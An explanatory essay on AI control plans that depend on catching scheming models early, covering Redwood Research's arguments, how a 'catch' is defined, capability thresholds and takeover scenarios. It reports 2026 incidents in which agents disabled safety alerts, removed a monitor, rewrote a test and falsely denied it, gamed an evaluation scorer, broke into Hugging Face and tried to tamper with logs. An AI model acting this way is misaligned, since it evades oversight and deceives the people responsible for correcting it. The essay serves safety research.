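# AI control strategies that depend on catching misaligned models in the act

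## The plan and the premises it rests on

AI control is the branch of AI safety about preventing an AI system from causing a catastrophe even if it is trying to. Some control strategies accept that a developer may be running a model that works against it. They depend on catching the model in an early attempt to do serious harm, proving what the attempt was, and changing course before a later attempt does irreversible harm. These strategies need a gap between the attempts people can catch and those they cannot undo, and researchers disagree about how large that gap is.

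*Catching AIs red-handed*, published in January 2024 by Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a hypothetical AI laboratory that runs many copies of one model as programmers. One copy leaves a subtle flaw in security-critical software. Another copy, which reviews the code, writes tests that avoid the flaw, although any ordinary set of tests would have exposed it. A third writes code that triggers the flaw and tries to use it to get root access (full administrative control) on a machine in the data centre. An automated monitor flags that last step, a human investigates, and the laboratory works back from there to the other two copies. The flaw alone could pass for a bug, but together with the evasive tests and the attempted break-in, it is hard to explain as anything but part of a plan.

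### Misalignment, scheming and control

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend and would reject. A misaligned model is scheming only if it deliberately hides those aims in order to pursue them later. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real incidents drawn from public sources, classes misaligned behaviour that isn't covert as only "scheming-related". Its cases include coding agents that schemed to get past guardrails against deleting files, which led to the loss of important files.

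An attempt here means an action, or a linked set of actions, by which a model tries to bring about something hard to reverse. The model might copy its own weights (the numbers that make it up) to an outside computer, take over the data centre, or sabotage safety research. Greenblatt and Shlegeris use "escaping" as shorthand for most of these, including those in which the model never leaves the data centre. Shlegeris worries more about a model taking over the data centre than about one getting out onto the internet. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that a copy on the internet starts with no money and hardly any computing power, whereas the data centre may hold enough hardware to run 100,000 copies.

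Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* distinguishes two ways for developers to be safe from a scheming model. Alignment means making sure that the model does not scheme, and control means making sure that it cannot get past the safeguards even if it does. A catastrophe from scheming then requires both to fail.

Control is attractive because it replaces a question about a model's motives with one about its abilities. Nobody can yet confidently infer a model's intentions from its behaviour, because a scheming model would also behave well when examined. It is easier to test whether a model can beat a given set of safeguards, at least when the model is not far more capable than the people testing it. Companies with serious security already take this approach with their staff. They assume that some employees may be spies and arrange things so that a few spies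 cannot do much damage.

### Why a catch counts as a success

Greenblatt and Shlegeris argue that safety researchers should aim for the property that "if it's scheming, the model won't successfully cause a catastrophe before we catch it". This standard is weaker than requiring that nothing terrible ever happens while the model is in use, because a deployment also meets it if the laboratory catches the model first, whatever might have happened afterwards.

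They illustrate the standard with an imagined control evaluation, a test in which people play the scheming model and look for the best attack on the safeguards. The developer catches the model before deployment in 30% of runs and during deployment in another 60%. In 9.5% the model neither succeeds nor gives itself away, and in the remaining 0.5% it escapes. By the proposed standard, the safeguards worked in 99.5% of runs. But Redwood Research estimates that when an evaluation puts the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1%, the true chance is probably more like 5% to 20%, because the testers may have missed an attack or misjudged what the model can do.

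The count stops at the first catch because that catch changes the situation. The developer now knows it has a serious misalignment problem, which makes it far more likely to stop. It also has an example to study and evidence to show other developers and governments. Shlegeris described this to 80,000 Hours as a game in which every attempt has one of three outcomes: the model succeeds and people have lost, people catch it and the first stage of the game ends, or the attempt fails without anyone recognising it and the game continues.

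The arithmetic of such a game is friendlier than it looks. Let *s* be the chance that a given attempt succeeds and *c* the chance that it ends in a catch, and suppose that neither changes from one attempt to the next. If the model keeps trying until one or the other happens, its chance of succeeding first is

*s* + (1 − *s* − *c*)*s* + (1 − *s* − *c*)²*s* + … = *s* / (*s* + *c*).

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 9% chance of being caught, the model has a 10% chance of succeeding before it is caught, however many attempts it takes. Shlegeris used this point to criticize a common way of adding up risk. Suppose a laboratory deploys a model in 100 settings, and an attempt in any of them would have a 10% chance of success and a 90% chance of being caught. Treating the settings as 100 separate risks makes disaster look almost certain. But if the first catch stops further attempts,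 the laboratory has a 90% chance of catching the model before it succeeds. As the interviewer Rob Wiblin pointed out, this assumes that a catch does stop further attempts, or at least changes the situation a great deal.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris also reversed an older argument. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", the first time a failure would be unrecoverable. He attributes most of the danger to the fact that developers cannot learn from a failure that kills everyone, as they can from the survivable failures of weaker systems.

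Greenblatt and Shlegeris answer that the model is under a similar constraint. If people catch it making an attempt, its developers may withdraw it, and even if they keep it running, they know what to look for. The model therefore has only a few chances. It also cannot rehearse the way human testers can, by trying another attack when one fails, because a failure that its developers see usually leaves it worse off than before.

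Getting caught is more damaging to an AI model than to a human conspirator because copies of a model share the same weights. Probably either all of the copies are scheming or none are. A laboratory that catches one copy therefore has grounds to distrust every copy it runs, whereas Google would learn little about the rest of its staff from finding one spy among them.

The simplest policy built on this reasoning is what Greenblatt and Shlegeris call a catch-then-shut-down plan, in which the developer monitors the deployed model and withdraws it if it is caught scheming. They concede that deploying a model on those terms may be a mistake, but they think it can be rational for a developer that considers scheming unlikely. Their example is a laboratory that starts with a 25% estimate of the chance of scheming, taken from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and lowers it to 10% after later evidence.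 Such a laboratory might develop the means to catch a schemer without taking on the much larger effort of using one safely. The plan can also serve as a compromise within a company whose people disagree about how likely scheming is.

Shlegeris later gave 80,000 Hours another reason. He would be surprised if anyone got the probability of scheming below 5% before the decisive period, and he expects developers to deploy anyway, some because they fear more careless competitors.

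By June 2026 at least one large developer was making related plans. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind treats the AI agents it runs internally as possible insider threats, like a rogue employee with access to the office. The company judges its monitoring by the fraction of traffic it covers, the fraction of misaligned behaviour it catches, and the time it takes to respond. It also wants to block the most dangerous actions before they run, so its plan does not depend only on catching misbehaviour.

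### The five premises

Greenblatt and Shlegeris do not lay their argument out as a list, but the plan needs five things to be true.

1. A misaligned model makes an attempt before it could win outright.
2. Someone notices.
3. The evidence shows that the model acted on purpose.
4. The response lowers the risk from later attempts.
5. All this is finished before any model can make an unrecoverable attempt, one whose success would leave people unable to regain control.

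A model with catastrophic aims has to act on them at some point. The plan depends on it trying while it can still fail, because an early attempt gives people something to catch. If the model behaved well until success was assured, even the best monitoring would have nothing to detect before then.

An attempt can fail without anyone noticing it. A safeguard might discard a suspicious piece of code and ask the model for another version without showing the first to a human. Or one copy of the model might begin a break-in that the next copy fails to continue because it doesn't recognise what the first was doing. Redwood Research would much rather catch the model than merely have it fail, since an unnoticed failure averts the harm but the developer learns nothing from it. Unnoticed failures are a real possibility because there is so much work to check. Shlegeris imagines a company, perhaps in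 2028, with about 1,000 research staff and 100,000 copies of its newest model, each working about fifteen times as fast as a person. In his examples, humans have the capacity to inspect roughly one action in a thousand.

The plan needs the premise about purpose because odd behaviour has many causes. Shah and Flynn report that when Google DeepMind analysed a million tasks by coding agents, most of the events its system flagged did not come from adversarial intent. Often the agent had misread the situation or was too eager to do what the user wanted. Catching a misaligned model therefore requires both discovering an attempt and having evidence strong enough to show that the model meant it.

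The plan therefore suits acute failures, in which a model does one decisive harmful thing, such as hacking the data centre. Shlegeris expects such acts to be rare and very incriminating. He thinks that once a whole safety team examines one, they will see that it could not have been an accident. Chronic failures are harder to fit into the plan because the harm builds up from many small acts, none of which is conclusive. *Catching AIs red-handed* mostly sets them aside, though it suggests that similar strategies could handle them.

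In episode 27 of the AXRP podcast, Greenblatt told Daniel Filan (2024) that the baseline response after a catch is to stop and tell the world, since other developers are probably running models in a comparable state. A plan can't assume that developers will do this. In *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, Redwood Research insists on considering developers who knowingly keep deploying a scheming model. A plan for such developers assumes they can use what they learned from the catch to make the next attempt less likely to succeed.

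Work on emergencies divides the task in much the same way. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out a sequence of detection, verification, response and recovery. The first three correspond to noticing an attempt, establishing what it was and acting on it. Gruetzemacher also draws a distinction that the last premise depends on. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher holds that these two cases call for different policies. People still need a response plan if regaining control is extremely costly, but if it is impossible, only work done beforehand can help.

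An unrecoverable attempt falls on the impossible side of that line, so the plan must succeed before any model can make one, including the successor that the same laboratory is already training and whatever its competitors are running. Redwood Research acknowledges that its approach will not work for arbitrarily powerful systems. It aims at models that are dangerous without safeguards but that humans can still understand, so the plan applies only within a limited range of capability, called the capability band.

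The last premise therefore sets the time allowed for the other four. Let *T* be the time between when a model could first make an attempt that people could catch and when some model could make an unrecoverable one. The plan works only if *W* + *D* + *R* is less than *T*, where *W* is the wait until a model actually makes an attempt, *D* is the lag from the attempt to its recognition, and *R* is the lag from recognition to a change that lowers the risk. A laboratory that takes two months to recognise an attempt and another month to act on it can do every step competently and still be too late if a model capable of an unrecoverable attempt arrives ten weeks after the first attempt.

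## What counts as catching a model

The lag *D* runs from a model's attempt until the developer recognizes it as one. An engineer who finds a deleted test or an odd login hasn't caught a model until they recognize that it was part of such an attempt.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris, in an appendix to their Redwood Research essay, count a model as caught when its developer can find inputs on which it takes catastrophic actions with probabilities "way higher than you'd expect if the model wasn't purposefully looking for opportunities". An input is everything in the model's context when it acts, including its instructions, the files it has open and any messages from other copies. The developer has a catch if it can show that *p* is far larger than *q*, where *p* is the probability that the deployed model takes the catastrophic action on such an input and *q* is the probability that a model not purposefully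 looking for opportunities would take it.

Engineers can test whether a dangerous change was an accident by rerunning the model from the same point. Suppose they think an innocent model would make that change once in 10,000 runs. They rerun the model 20 times, and it makes the change five times. If their estimate is right, the chance of an innocent model doing that is less than one in a quadrillion.

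A high *p* doesn't show that a model acted on purpose, because a model that misreads an instruction may misread it the same way on every run. *q* is difficult to estimate because the engineers have to work out what an honest but fallible model would do with the same input, and they may have no such model to compare with.

The definition covers only the model that the developer has deployed or is about to deploy. Catching a different model trained in a similar way might justify a shutdown or convince a government. It is much less useful to a developer that wants to keep the original model running, because most methods for preventing that model's next attempt need examples of its own behaviour.

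The developer must also be able to point to something the model did. Researchers can search for strange inputs, such as strings of random characters, that provoke terrible behaviour. Redwood Research doesn't generally count behaviour found this way as a catch, because the search may have tricked the model into scheming that it would not otherwise have done.

Finally, the act must be hard to explain as an accident. Greenblatt and Shlegeris think a developer can probably arrange its safeguards so that no model can escape without doing something clearly intentional. If one accidental-looking bug could let a model out, the developer might never be able to prove that the model meant to escape.

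The main text of the essay describes a catch as strong direct evidence of scheming, but according to the appendix, a model might do something intentionally bad for a less worrying reason. Even a good catch therefore shows only that the model acted badly on purpose, and the developer still has to find out why.

### Four ways an attempt can end

A model's attempt to misbehave can succeed, be caught, fail without anyone noticing, or be blocked by a safeguard without anyone investigating. The last two outcomes need different remedies.

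A model's attempt can fail without triggering an alarm. For example, a later copy of the model might drop the attempt because it has information suggesting that the timing is bad. If that copy doesn't report what it saw, the developer will learn of the attempt only by going back through old records with better tools.

A blocked attempt triggers a safeguard, such as a request for another version of some suspicious code, but it can still go uninvestigated. In the system that Redwood Research describes, an action must look much more suspicious to reach a human reviewer than to trigger the safeguard. Human reviewers can also ask for a less suspicious version and move on without investigating. In these cases the developer already has the evidence, so it could learn more just by investigating more of the attempts it blocks.

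Whether anyone investigates a blocked attempt affects the model's odds. In the earlier example, each attempt had a 1% chance of success and a 9% chance of a catch, so the model had a 10% chance of succeeding before it was caught. If half of those catches became blocks that nobody investigated, its chance would rise to 1 / (1 + 4.5), or about 18%. The model would get more attempts, each still with a 1% chance of success.

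### Acute and chronic failures

An acute failure can supply all the evidence at once. The laboratory mentioned earlier, which puts the chance of scheming at 10%, starts with odds of 1 to 9. If it finds a suspicious act that a schemer would be ten times as likely to commit as an honest model, the chance of scheming rises to about 53%. Three such acts, if independent, multiply the original odds by 1,000 and raise the chance to about 99%. The linked acts of the AI programmers in Redwood's example are evidence of this kind.

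In a chronic failure, each act might be only 1.1 times as likely to come from a saboteur as from an innocent model, so it would take about 73 acts to multiply the odds of sabotage by 1,000. Even that figure is optimistic, because the acts may share an innocent cause. A model with one careless habit can leave the same security hole in a hundred programs. To rule that out, investigators would have to show that the errors form a pattern that carelessness does not explain, such as clustering in the software guarding the model. Greenblatt and Shlegeris think people could probably establish that the acts were deliberate by looking at them together, at least in principle. Redwood Research still finds chronic failures much more confusing to reason about.

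### Acts and other evidence

Acute and chronic failures both provide behavioural evidence, since someone has observed the conduct the developer feared. A developer could also become confident that its model is scheming without observing any such conduct. The model might confess, perhaps as part of a deal, or discuss deceiving its trainers in its written reasoning without ever deciding to act. In an example from Redwood Research, testers convince a model that the safeguards always go down for maintenance on Sundays, and it tries to escape as soon as it believes it is Sunday.

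It is easy to get a model to confess, but the confession is hard to interpret. *Scheming in the wild*, the study of public incidents, describes an agent that had recommended a design which kept it at the centre of a system. When the user confronted it, it agreed that this was a "control bias". Another agent said it had invented results "so you'd stop being angry". Either admission could be true, or it could have been prompted by the user's question.

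Written reasoning has become less reliable evidence too. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can intentionally manipulate its chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem, to hide incriminating information. It seems more likely to do so when it suspects that someone is watching, according to Transformer, a publication that covers AI. OpenAI acknowledged that this ability makes the chain of thought less trustworthy for detecting misalignment. An innocent-looking chain of thought is therefore weak evidence of innocence. Incriminating reasoning also needs careful interpretation, because what a model writes doesn't always match the process that produced its answer.

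A different weakness of tests is that someone designed the situation. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests, built with the evaluation group Apollo Research, that measured how often models withheld or distorted task-relevant information. Further training cut the rate from 13% to 0.4% in the model o3, but OpenAI warned that models' growing ability to recognize a test may have affected the results. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in experimental scenarios. A sceptic can reply that the models were playing a part written into the scenario.

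The same objection is stronger when researchers deliberately build a misaligned model to study. Redwood Research expects such experiments to be confusing to interpret and unlikely to produce agreement. The experiments also risk sabotage if the researchers started from a model that was already scheming.

Catching a model misbehaving in ordinary use avoids most of these objections because nobody staged the situation. Outsiders can understand that a program stole a password without a theory of how neural networks represent goals, and other engineers can check the logs. Looking for acts also makes sense in principle, because a model can't attack without acting, but it might not confess, and a trick about Sundays might not work on it.

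But an act alone does not show why a model did it. In the best-documented incidents of 2026, investigators had a clear record of what the agents did. To work out why, they relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning and messages, which are less persuasive evidence than actions.

### Three cases from 2026

On 3 October 2026, an OpenAI agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off safety alerts. A researcher had asked it to build evaluation tasks from staff feedback in Slack and had told it not to post anything there. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, the agent treated this instruction as also covering automatic safety notifications.

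Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) gives a fuller account, which is harder to explain as an agent reading an instruction too broadly. When the misalignment monitor stalled, the agent at first concluded that the instruction did not cover safety alerts. A subagent handling part of the work agreed and warned against silencing them. The agent then reversed itself. On its orders, the subagent emptied the lists of alert recipients and made suppressing alerts a condition of saving any result. The agent told the researcher only that no messages had gone out, which was true but omitted that the alerts had been suppressed.

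OpenAI has the model and a record of the act, but no good estimate of *q*, the chance that a merely overzealous model would have done the same. SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*, a Czech report, adds that the agent applied the researcher's instruction to the alerts 82 messages after receiving it. That could mean the agent had lost track of what the instruction was for or was looking for an excuse. The monitor also kept recording its findings, although no human received an alert. OpenAI caught an agent weakening its oversight, but there is no evidence that the agent did so to bring about anything hard to reverse.

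The 6 October incident is closer to a catch. A user asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a reference program into existing code without changing the user's tools. Another agent had told Astra never to disable the monitor. According to Help Net Security, Astra passed the job to a subagent and loosened the requirement, so that monitoring only had to be "as appropriate" to the reference code. Both agents took this as permission to drop the monitor. They also replaced a test that ensured the monitor was present with one that required it to be absent. Astra then reported that the work was done and didn't mention any of this.

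When the user asked directly, Astra replied, "No [] I did not remove an enabled monitor from it", according to The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* reports that Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the agent "lied". He may well be right, because a model that removed the monitor by mistake would have no obvious reason to deny it. But Astra specified an "enabled" monitor, so it may have wrongly believed that the monitor had not been running. An agent can also lose track of what its subagent did.

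The removal may also have an innocent explanation. The reference program had no monitor, and OpenAI does not require one when it evaluates weaker models, according to SMARTmania. An agent copying the program faithfully might have treated the lack of monitoring as another setting to match. On the present evidence, OpenAI caught a false statement about a safeguard that the agent had removed. It is still unclear why the agent removed it, and OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for either incident.

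The company's planned tests are close to what the definition of a catch requires. It intends to estimate *p* by resampling how the agents continue from the same point, and to run paired evaluations and probe the models' internal activity. In one useful pair, an agent would do the same copying job in two versions, one with a monitor missing from the reference code and one with a harmless component missing. If the agent dropped both equally often, it would probably be copying too literally, but if it dropped the monitor far more often, that would be evidence of a tendency to evade oversight.

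OpenAI has also seen several cases in which agents launched new workloads with monitoring turned off. No single case seems conclusive, so together they pose the problem of a chronic failure. The company has since updated its automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable the monitor. This strengthens the safeguard, but unless someone investigates the blocked attempts, behavior that would have counted as a catch could go unnoticed.

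Purpose is much clearer in the attack of July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Misreading an instruction can't explain everything the agents did. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarizes a review he carried out with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Within four hours, the agents had developed a universal way to cheat on the evaluation. They then spent days trying to trick the automated scorer into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. In the attack itself, they stole credentials and exploited two previously unknown vulnerabilities.

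The review found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* explains that this was because the agents could already forge the codes that served as proof of success, but believed the scorer would check their transcripts and detect how they had obtained the codes. They therefore looked for ways to rewrite the transcripts. In fact, the scorer never read transcripts. Of the tasks the agents discussed, 93% were among the 198, out of 898 in the evaluation, that no model had ever solved.

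This incident counts as catching a model reward hacking, which means earning a score by means its developers did not intend. OpenAI described the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The incident is much weaker evidence of scheming. The agents did try to hide what they had done, but the review describes their motive as getting a passing score, not gaining power over the people running the test. Greenblatt and Shlegeris allow for this, saying that their reasoning applies to any catastrophic misalignment, including the kind that might grow out of reward-seeking.

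The attack also shows that the four outcomes can overlap when a success is recoverable. The agents broke into Hugging Face, but people later discovered the whole operation. The review found no evidence that the agents managed to rewrite their transcripts.

The finding about motive is less certain than the finding about purpose. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, so they relied partly on AI agents to find patterns. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models in the attack, and the investigators considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers. Most of the attackers ran on an internal research model, and all of them lacked the usual cybersecurity guardrails, so the case is weak evidence of how OpenAI's public products would behave. Some agents declined to take part in the attack or stopped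 at particular steps. Copies of a model can evidently behave differently in different circumstances, which is a good reason to define a catch by how likely a model is to behave a certain way on particular inputs.

### Incidents that users reported

The October and July incidents came from one company's internal systems. For *Scheming in the wild*, Tommy Shaffer Shane and two colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London searched public posts on X. They looked for posts that mentioned AI alongside words suggesting deception or alarm and included an image or a link to a shared conversation. One language model removed the clearly irrelevant posts. A second, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the rest from 0 to 9 for the strength and credibility of the evidence. The researchers then merged reports of the same event.

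The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and returned 3,391,950 posts, of which 183,420 passed the first screen. Only 895 scored 5 or more, and these described 698 separate incidents. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first screen rose only 1.7-fold, so an increase in people posting about scheming does not fully explain the rise.

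Most of the evidence was modest. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. A score of 5 means the post contains clear evidence of odd behaviour and a scheming-related explanation is more plausible than a mundane one, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful. In the incident that scored 8, an agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post shaming him.

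The scoring was fairly reliable. Two human experts rated 52 posts with an agreement of 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus at 0.77. But the posts support only limited conclusions. People can fake screenshots or leave out context, and the study covered only one platform, whose users include many programmers. Companies may keep their own incidents confidential. No one knows how many conversations passed without incident, so the count cannot give a rate of misbehaviour. The increase might reflect worse behaviour, more capable agents, wider use or a greater willingness to report.

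The collection's most serious limit is the difficulty of attributing harm to scheming, which OpenAI also faced in October. An agent that misunderstands its instructions can cause even the more severe harms in the collection, such as deleted databases. Shaffer Shane and his colleagues say that it is difficult to determine conclusively whether any individual incident was scheming. A public post usually doesn't include enough information for anyone to rerun the model on the same input, so it can seldom meet Greenblatt and Shlegeris's definition. The collection is more useful as a source of leads, and as evidence that some behaviour previously seen in experiments also occurs in ordinary use.

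### How much proof to require

Greenblatt and Shlegeris want a developer to be "extremely confident" before it declares a catch, and they expect reaching that confidence to take a huge amount of investigation. One of their reasons is that a laboratory will not agree in advance to shut down a valuable model if a false alarm could trigger the shutdown. Evidence that is later discredited would also persuade nobody, and experiments based on a mistaken catch would mislead the people running them.

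Laboratories now run so many agents that a looser standard would soon produce false accusations. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that OpenAI's monitor had analysed tens of millions of internal coding sessions by March 2026. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. If a rule for declaring a catch were wrong only once in 100,000 sessions, ten million sessions would still produce 100 false catches, and people would soon stop believing reported catches. A scheming model could also exploit a looser standard by staging clumsy misbehaviour to draw the developer's attention to the wrong place.

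A drawback of the strict standard is that the time spent on proof counts towards *D*. A developer can reduce this delay by acting before it is certain. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest a series of escalating investigations, with the laboratory temporarily shut down during the largest. Weak evidence could then justify a pause or a loss of permissions, while a permanent withdrawal or a public accusation would require stronger proof.

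American agencies have adopted a definition that suits the early steps. On 16 October 2026, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance on "control incidents". The Vanguard USA reports that the term covers significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that compromise the operator's controls. Intent isn't part of the definition, so an operator can respond before working out why the agent acted. Both October incidents would probably qualify, and the attack on Hugging Face certainly would.

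OpenAI's response followed this order. When it published its account on 20 October, 17 days after the first incident and 14 days after the second, it had already tightened its automatic reviewer, but the tests that might explain the agents' behaviour were still in preparation.

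## The range between a catchable attempt and an unrecoverable one

How much time a developer has to catch a model and respond depends on where three thresholds fall as models become more capable:

- A is the level of capability at which a misaligned model first makes attempts worth catching.
- U is the level at which an attempt could succeed for good.
- D is the level at which people can no longer detect attempts. It is a level of capability, unlike the lag *D*, which is a length of time.

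The capability band runs from A to the lower of U and D, so its width is min(U, D) − A. If U or D is below A, there is no band, because people could not detect or could not undo even the first attempt worth catching.

It also matters whether people first lose the ability to detect attempts or the ability to reverse them. If they lose detection first, models may keep making attempts that people could undo but no longer see, so the warnings stop while the danger grows. If they lose the ability to reverse attempts first, people may watch one happen and be unable to undo it.

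Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes a similar range, which he calls a "sweet spot". Models in this range are capable enough to do a great deal for safety, for instance by automating alignment research, but cannot disempower humanity given the countermeasures in place. Its upper edge is U. Its lower edge differs from A because it is the point where models become very useful, which might come before or after they start making attempts.

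Carlsmith thinks it is unclear whether anyone will benefit from the sweet spot. By the time models are useful enough, they may already be able to disempower humanity. Or the sweet spot may exist but be "too narrow-a-band" given the speed of progress. Both worries also apply to the capability band. He acknowledges that treating capability as a single quantity is a simplification. A real model might be much better than people at hacking but worse at running a business, so it could have some of the abilities a takeover needs long before it has the rest.

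### When attempts become worth catching

An attempt is worth catching if the model is competent enough that its behavior is hard to dismiss as confusion. Most engineers will dismiss a weak model's attempt to copy its weights to an address that doesn't exist. They will have a much harder time doing so if a stronger model steals a password, disguises the transfer of its weights and deletes the log.

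A also depends on the model's inclinations, including whether it would wait for a better chance. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports on tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it broke the rules, and attributed much of the difference to training. Two equally capable models can therefore have different values of A.

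Training can therefore narrow the band by accident. If it stops a model from making clumsy attempts without changing its aims, A rises and U stays the same. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests, modelled on the attack on Hugging Face, that gave models a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of the tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. A model that had only become more selective about when to misbehave could get the same score as Astra, though the most natural explanation is that Astra is better behaved, and OpenAI considers it the company's most aligned model.

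The Hugging Face attack shows that mid-2026 models could carry out an operation worth catching. It does not show where A lies for a model with catastrophic aims, because the agents seem to have wanted a passing score.

### Mass death and the loss of control

U concerns the loss of human control, not the number of deaths. Suppose a model helps to release an engineered virus that kills ten million people, and investigators trace the attack to the model. By Greenblatt and Shlegeris's standard, the safeguards have failed, because the catastrophe happened before the model was caught. But people still run the laboratories and the governments. Despite the deaths, the plan's reasoning still applies, because people can withdraw the model, study what it did and make a second attack less likely.

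A model might kill nobody but take over the data centres, communications and weapons that people would need to stop it. People might then have perfect evidence of what it did but no power to withdraw the model, and every step of the plan after the catch depends on that power.

One kind of disaster can lead to the other. A pandemic that left governments barely functioning would lower U for every model in use, because an attempt that people would normally defeat might succeed during the emergency.

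U is also not a sharp threshold, because each new model would probably have a somewhat better chance of taking over than the one before. Carlsmith's condition for the sweet spot is that models have no option for disempowering humanity that would succeed with "non-trivial probability", so the location of U depends on what people consider trivial. If one model would succeed once in 10,000 attempts and its successor once in 100, a government that tolerates a chance of one in 1,000 would place U between them.

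Passing U would not make disaster certain, because a model that could take over might not want to. Carlsmith calls the range beyond U the "spicy zone", where people rely on models choosing not to disempower them. A developer might still catch a model there if the model tried something small first, but the developer could no longer count on surviving an attempt it failed to stop.

### How outside defences move U

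Whether an attempt succeeds depends on the defences as well as the model. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol got very different results on two of AISI's simulated company networks. The first, "The Last Ones", is small and weakly defended. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the model had the best result on it in July 2026 and nearly completed the whole attack. The second, "Zero Energy", has much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and the model failed there every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

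The networks differ in other ways, so security may not explain the entire difference. In this case, much stronger defences held off only about one generation of models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, solved Zero Energy in every run it completed.

People outside the laboratory can raise U in many ways. A model that copies itself onto outside computers has to find and pay for hardware, and keep the copies running while others look for them. Carlsmith suggests using AI to write more secure software, watch for rogue AI activity and detect attempts to manipulate people. AI could also help develop rapid diagnostic tests and vaccines against engineered diseases. Ordinary competition also helps a little, because a rogue model will find it harder to make money if well-behaved models have already taken the easy opportunities.

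Recovery matters as much as prevention, because measures that make more kinds of damage reversible raise U even if they don't stop a single break-in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, practise their response to attacks, keep tested backups, and be able to isolate and restore compromised systems while essential services keep running. If a model wipes a hospital's records, a good backup turns a permanent loss into a few days of serious disruption.

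But defenders don't have long to act once a new capability appears. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The simplest version of the plan also fails for open-weight models, because a developer that catches one scheming can stop running it but can't withdraw the copies other people already have.

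### How many systems have to act together

U also depends on how many AI systems take part. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage (roughly, the ability to disempower humanity by trying).

An AI system has a unilateral advantage if it could take over without help from any other. Carlsmith counts copies of a model as one system if they share the same aims. For example, a laboratory's model, running as 100,000 copies, might seize its data centre and train a far more capable successor before anyone outside can respond. If the successor could then overcome every government and every rival's models, the original model had already passed U. Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent this by keeping any one system from becoming too powerful compared with the rest of the world. A single catch is especially useful in this case because it casts doubt on every copy.

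A group of AI systems has a coordination advantage if its members could take over by working together and are able to coordinate. Suppose one company's model writes software for banks and power stations, another company's model guards that software against intruders, and a third company's model monitors both. None of them could take over alone, because the others would expose it. But if all three found a private way to communicate and agreed on a plan, they could take over together, and there might be nobody left to raise the alarm.

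Blocking private communication between models would help, though Carlsmith expects this to be difficult once the models are far more capable than people. Investigators also learn less from catching one model than they would if all three were copies. If they prove that the software-writing model was plotting, they have a reason to examine the other two, but those have different weights and may be innocent.

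Misaligned models could overwhelm people without any agreement among themselves, by acting at about the same time. Suppose emergency teams can contain two escaped models a week, and each of twelve unrelated models will escape at some point in the year. If each escapes in a random week, the chance that three or more escape in the same week is only about 7%. But if a war disrupts the emergency teams, all twelve may have their best opportunity in the same few days. A visible escape by one model could have a similar effect if the others expected a crackdown and decided to act before it came.

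With a long-term correlation advantage, the attempts can be months apart and still add up to a loss of control. If one model escapes every two months and people need six months to find and remove it, an average of three will be loose at any time. If escapes become monthly, the average rises to six, which may be more than people can handle. Cutting the removal time to two months would then lower the average to two. Carlsmith considers this kind of advantage easier to prevent than the short-term kind, because people have more time to notice and correct each escape.

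A group of models can do at least as much as its strongest member, so an unrecoverable attempt generally becomes possible earlier for a group than for a single model. A sudden wave of uncoordinated attempts is even harder to rule out than a coordinated one, because the models don't need to be able to communicate. A developer that asks only whether its own best model could take over may therefore overestimate the range between a catchable attempt and an unrecoverable one.

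### When people can no longer detect attempts

Most of Redwood Research's methods for using one caught attempt to prevent another require people to understand what the model did. If models keep improving, they will presumably reach D eventually, though better tools for examining them could delay it.

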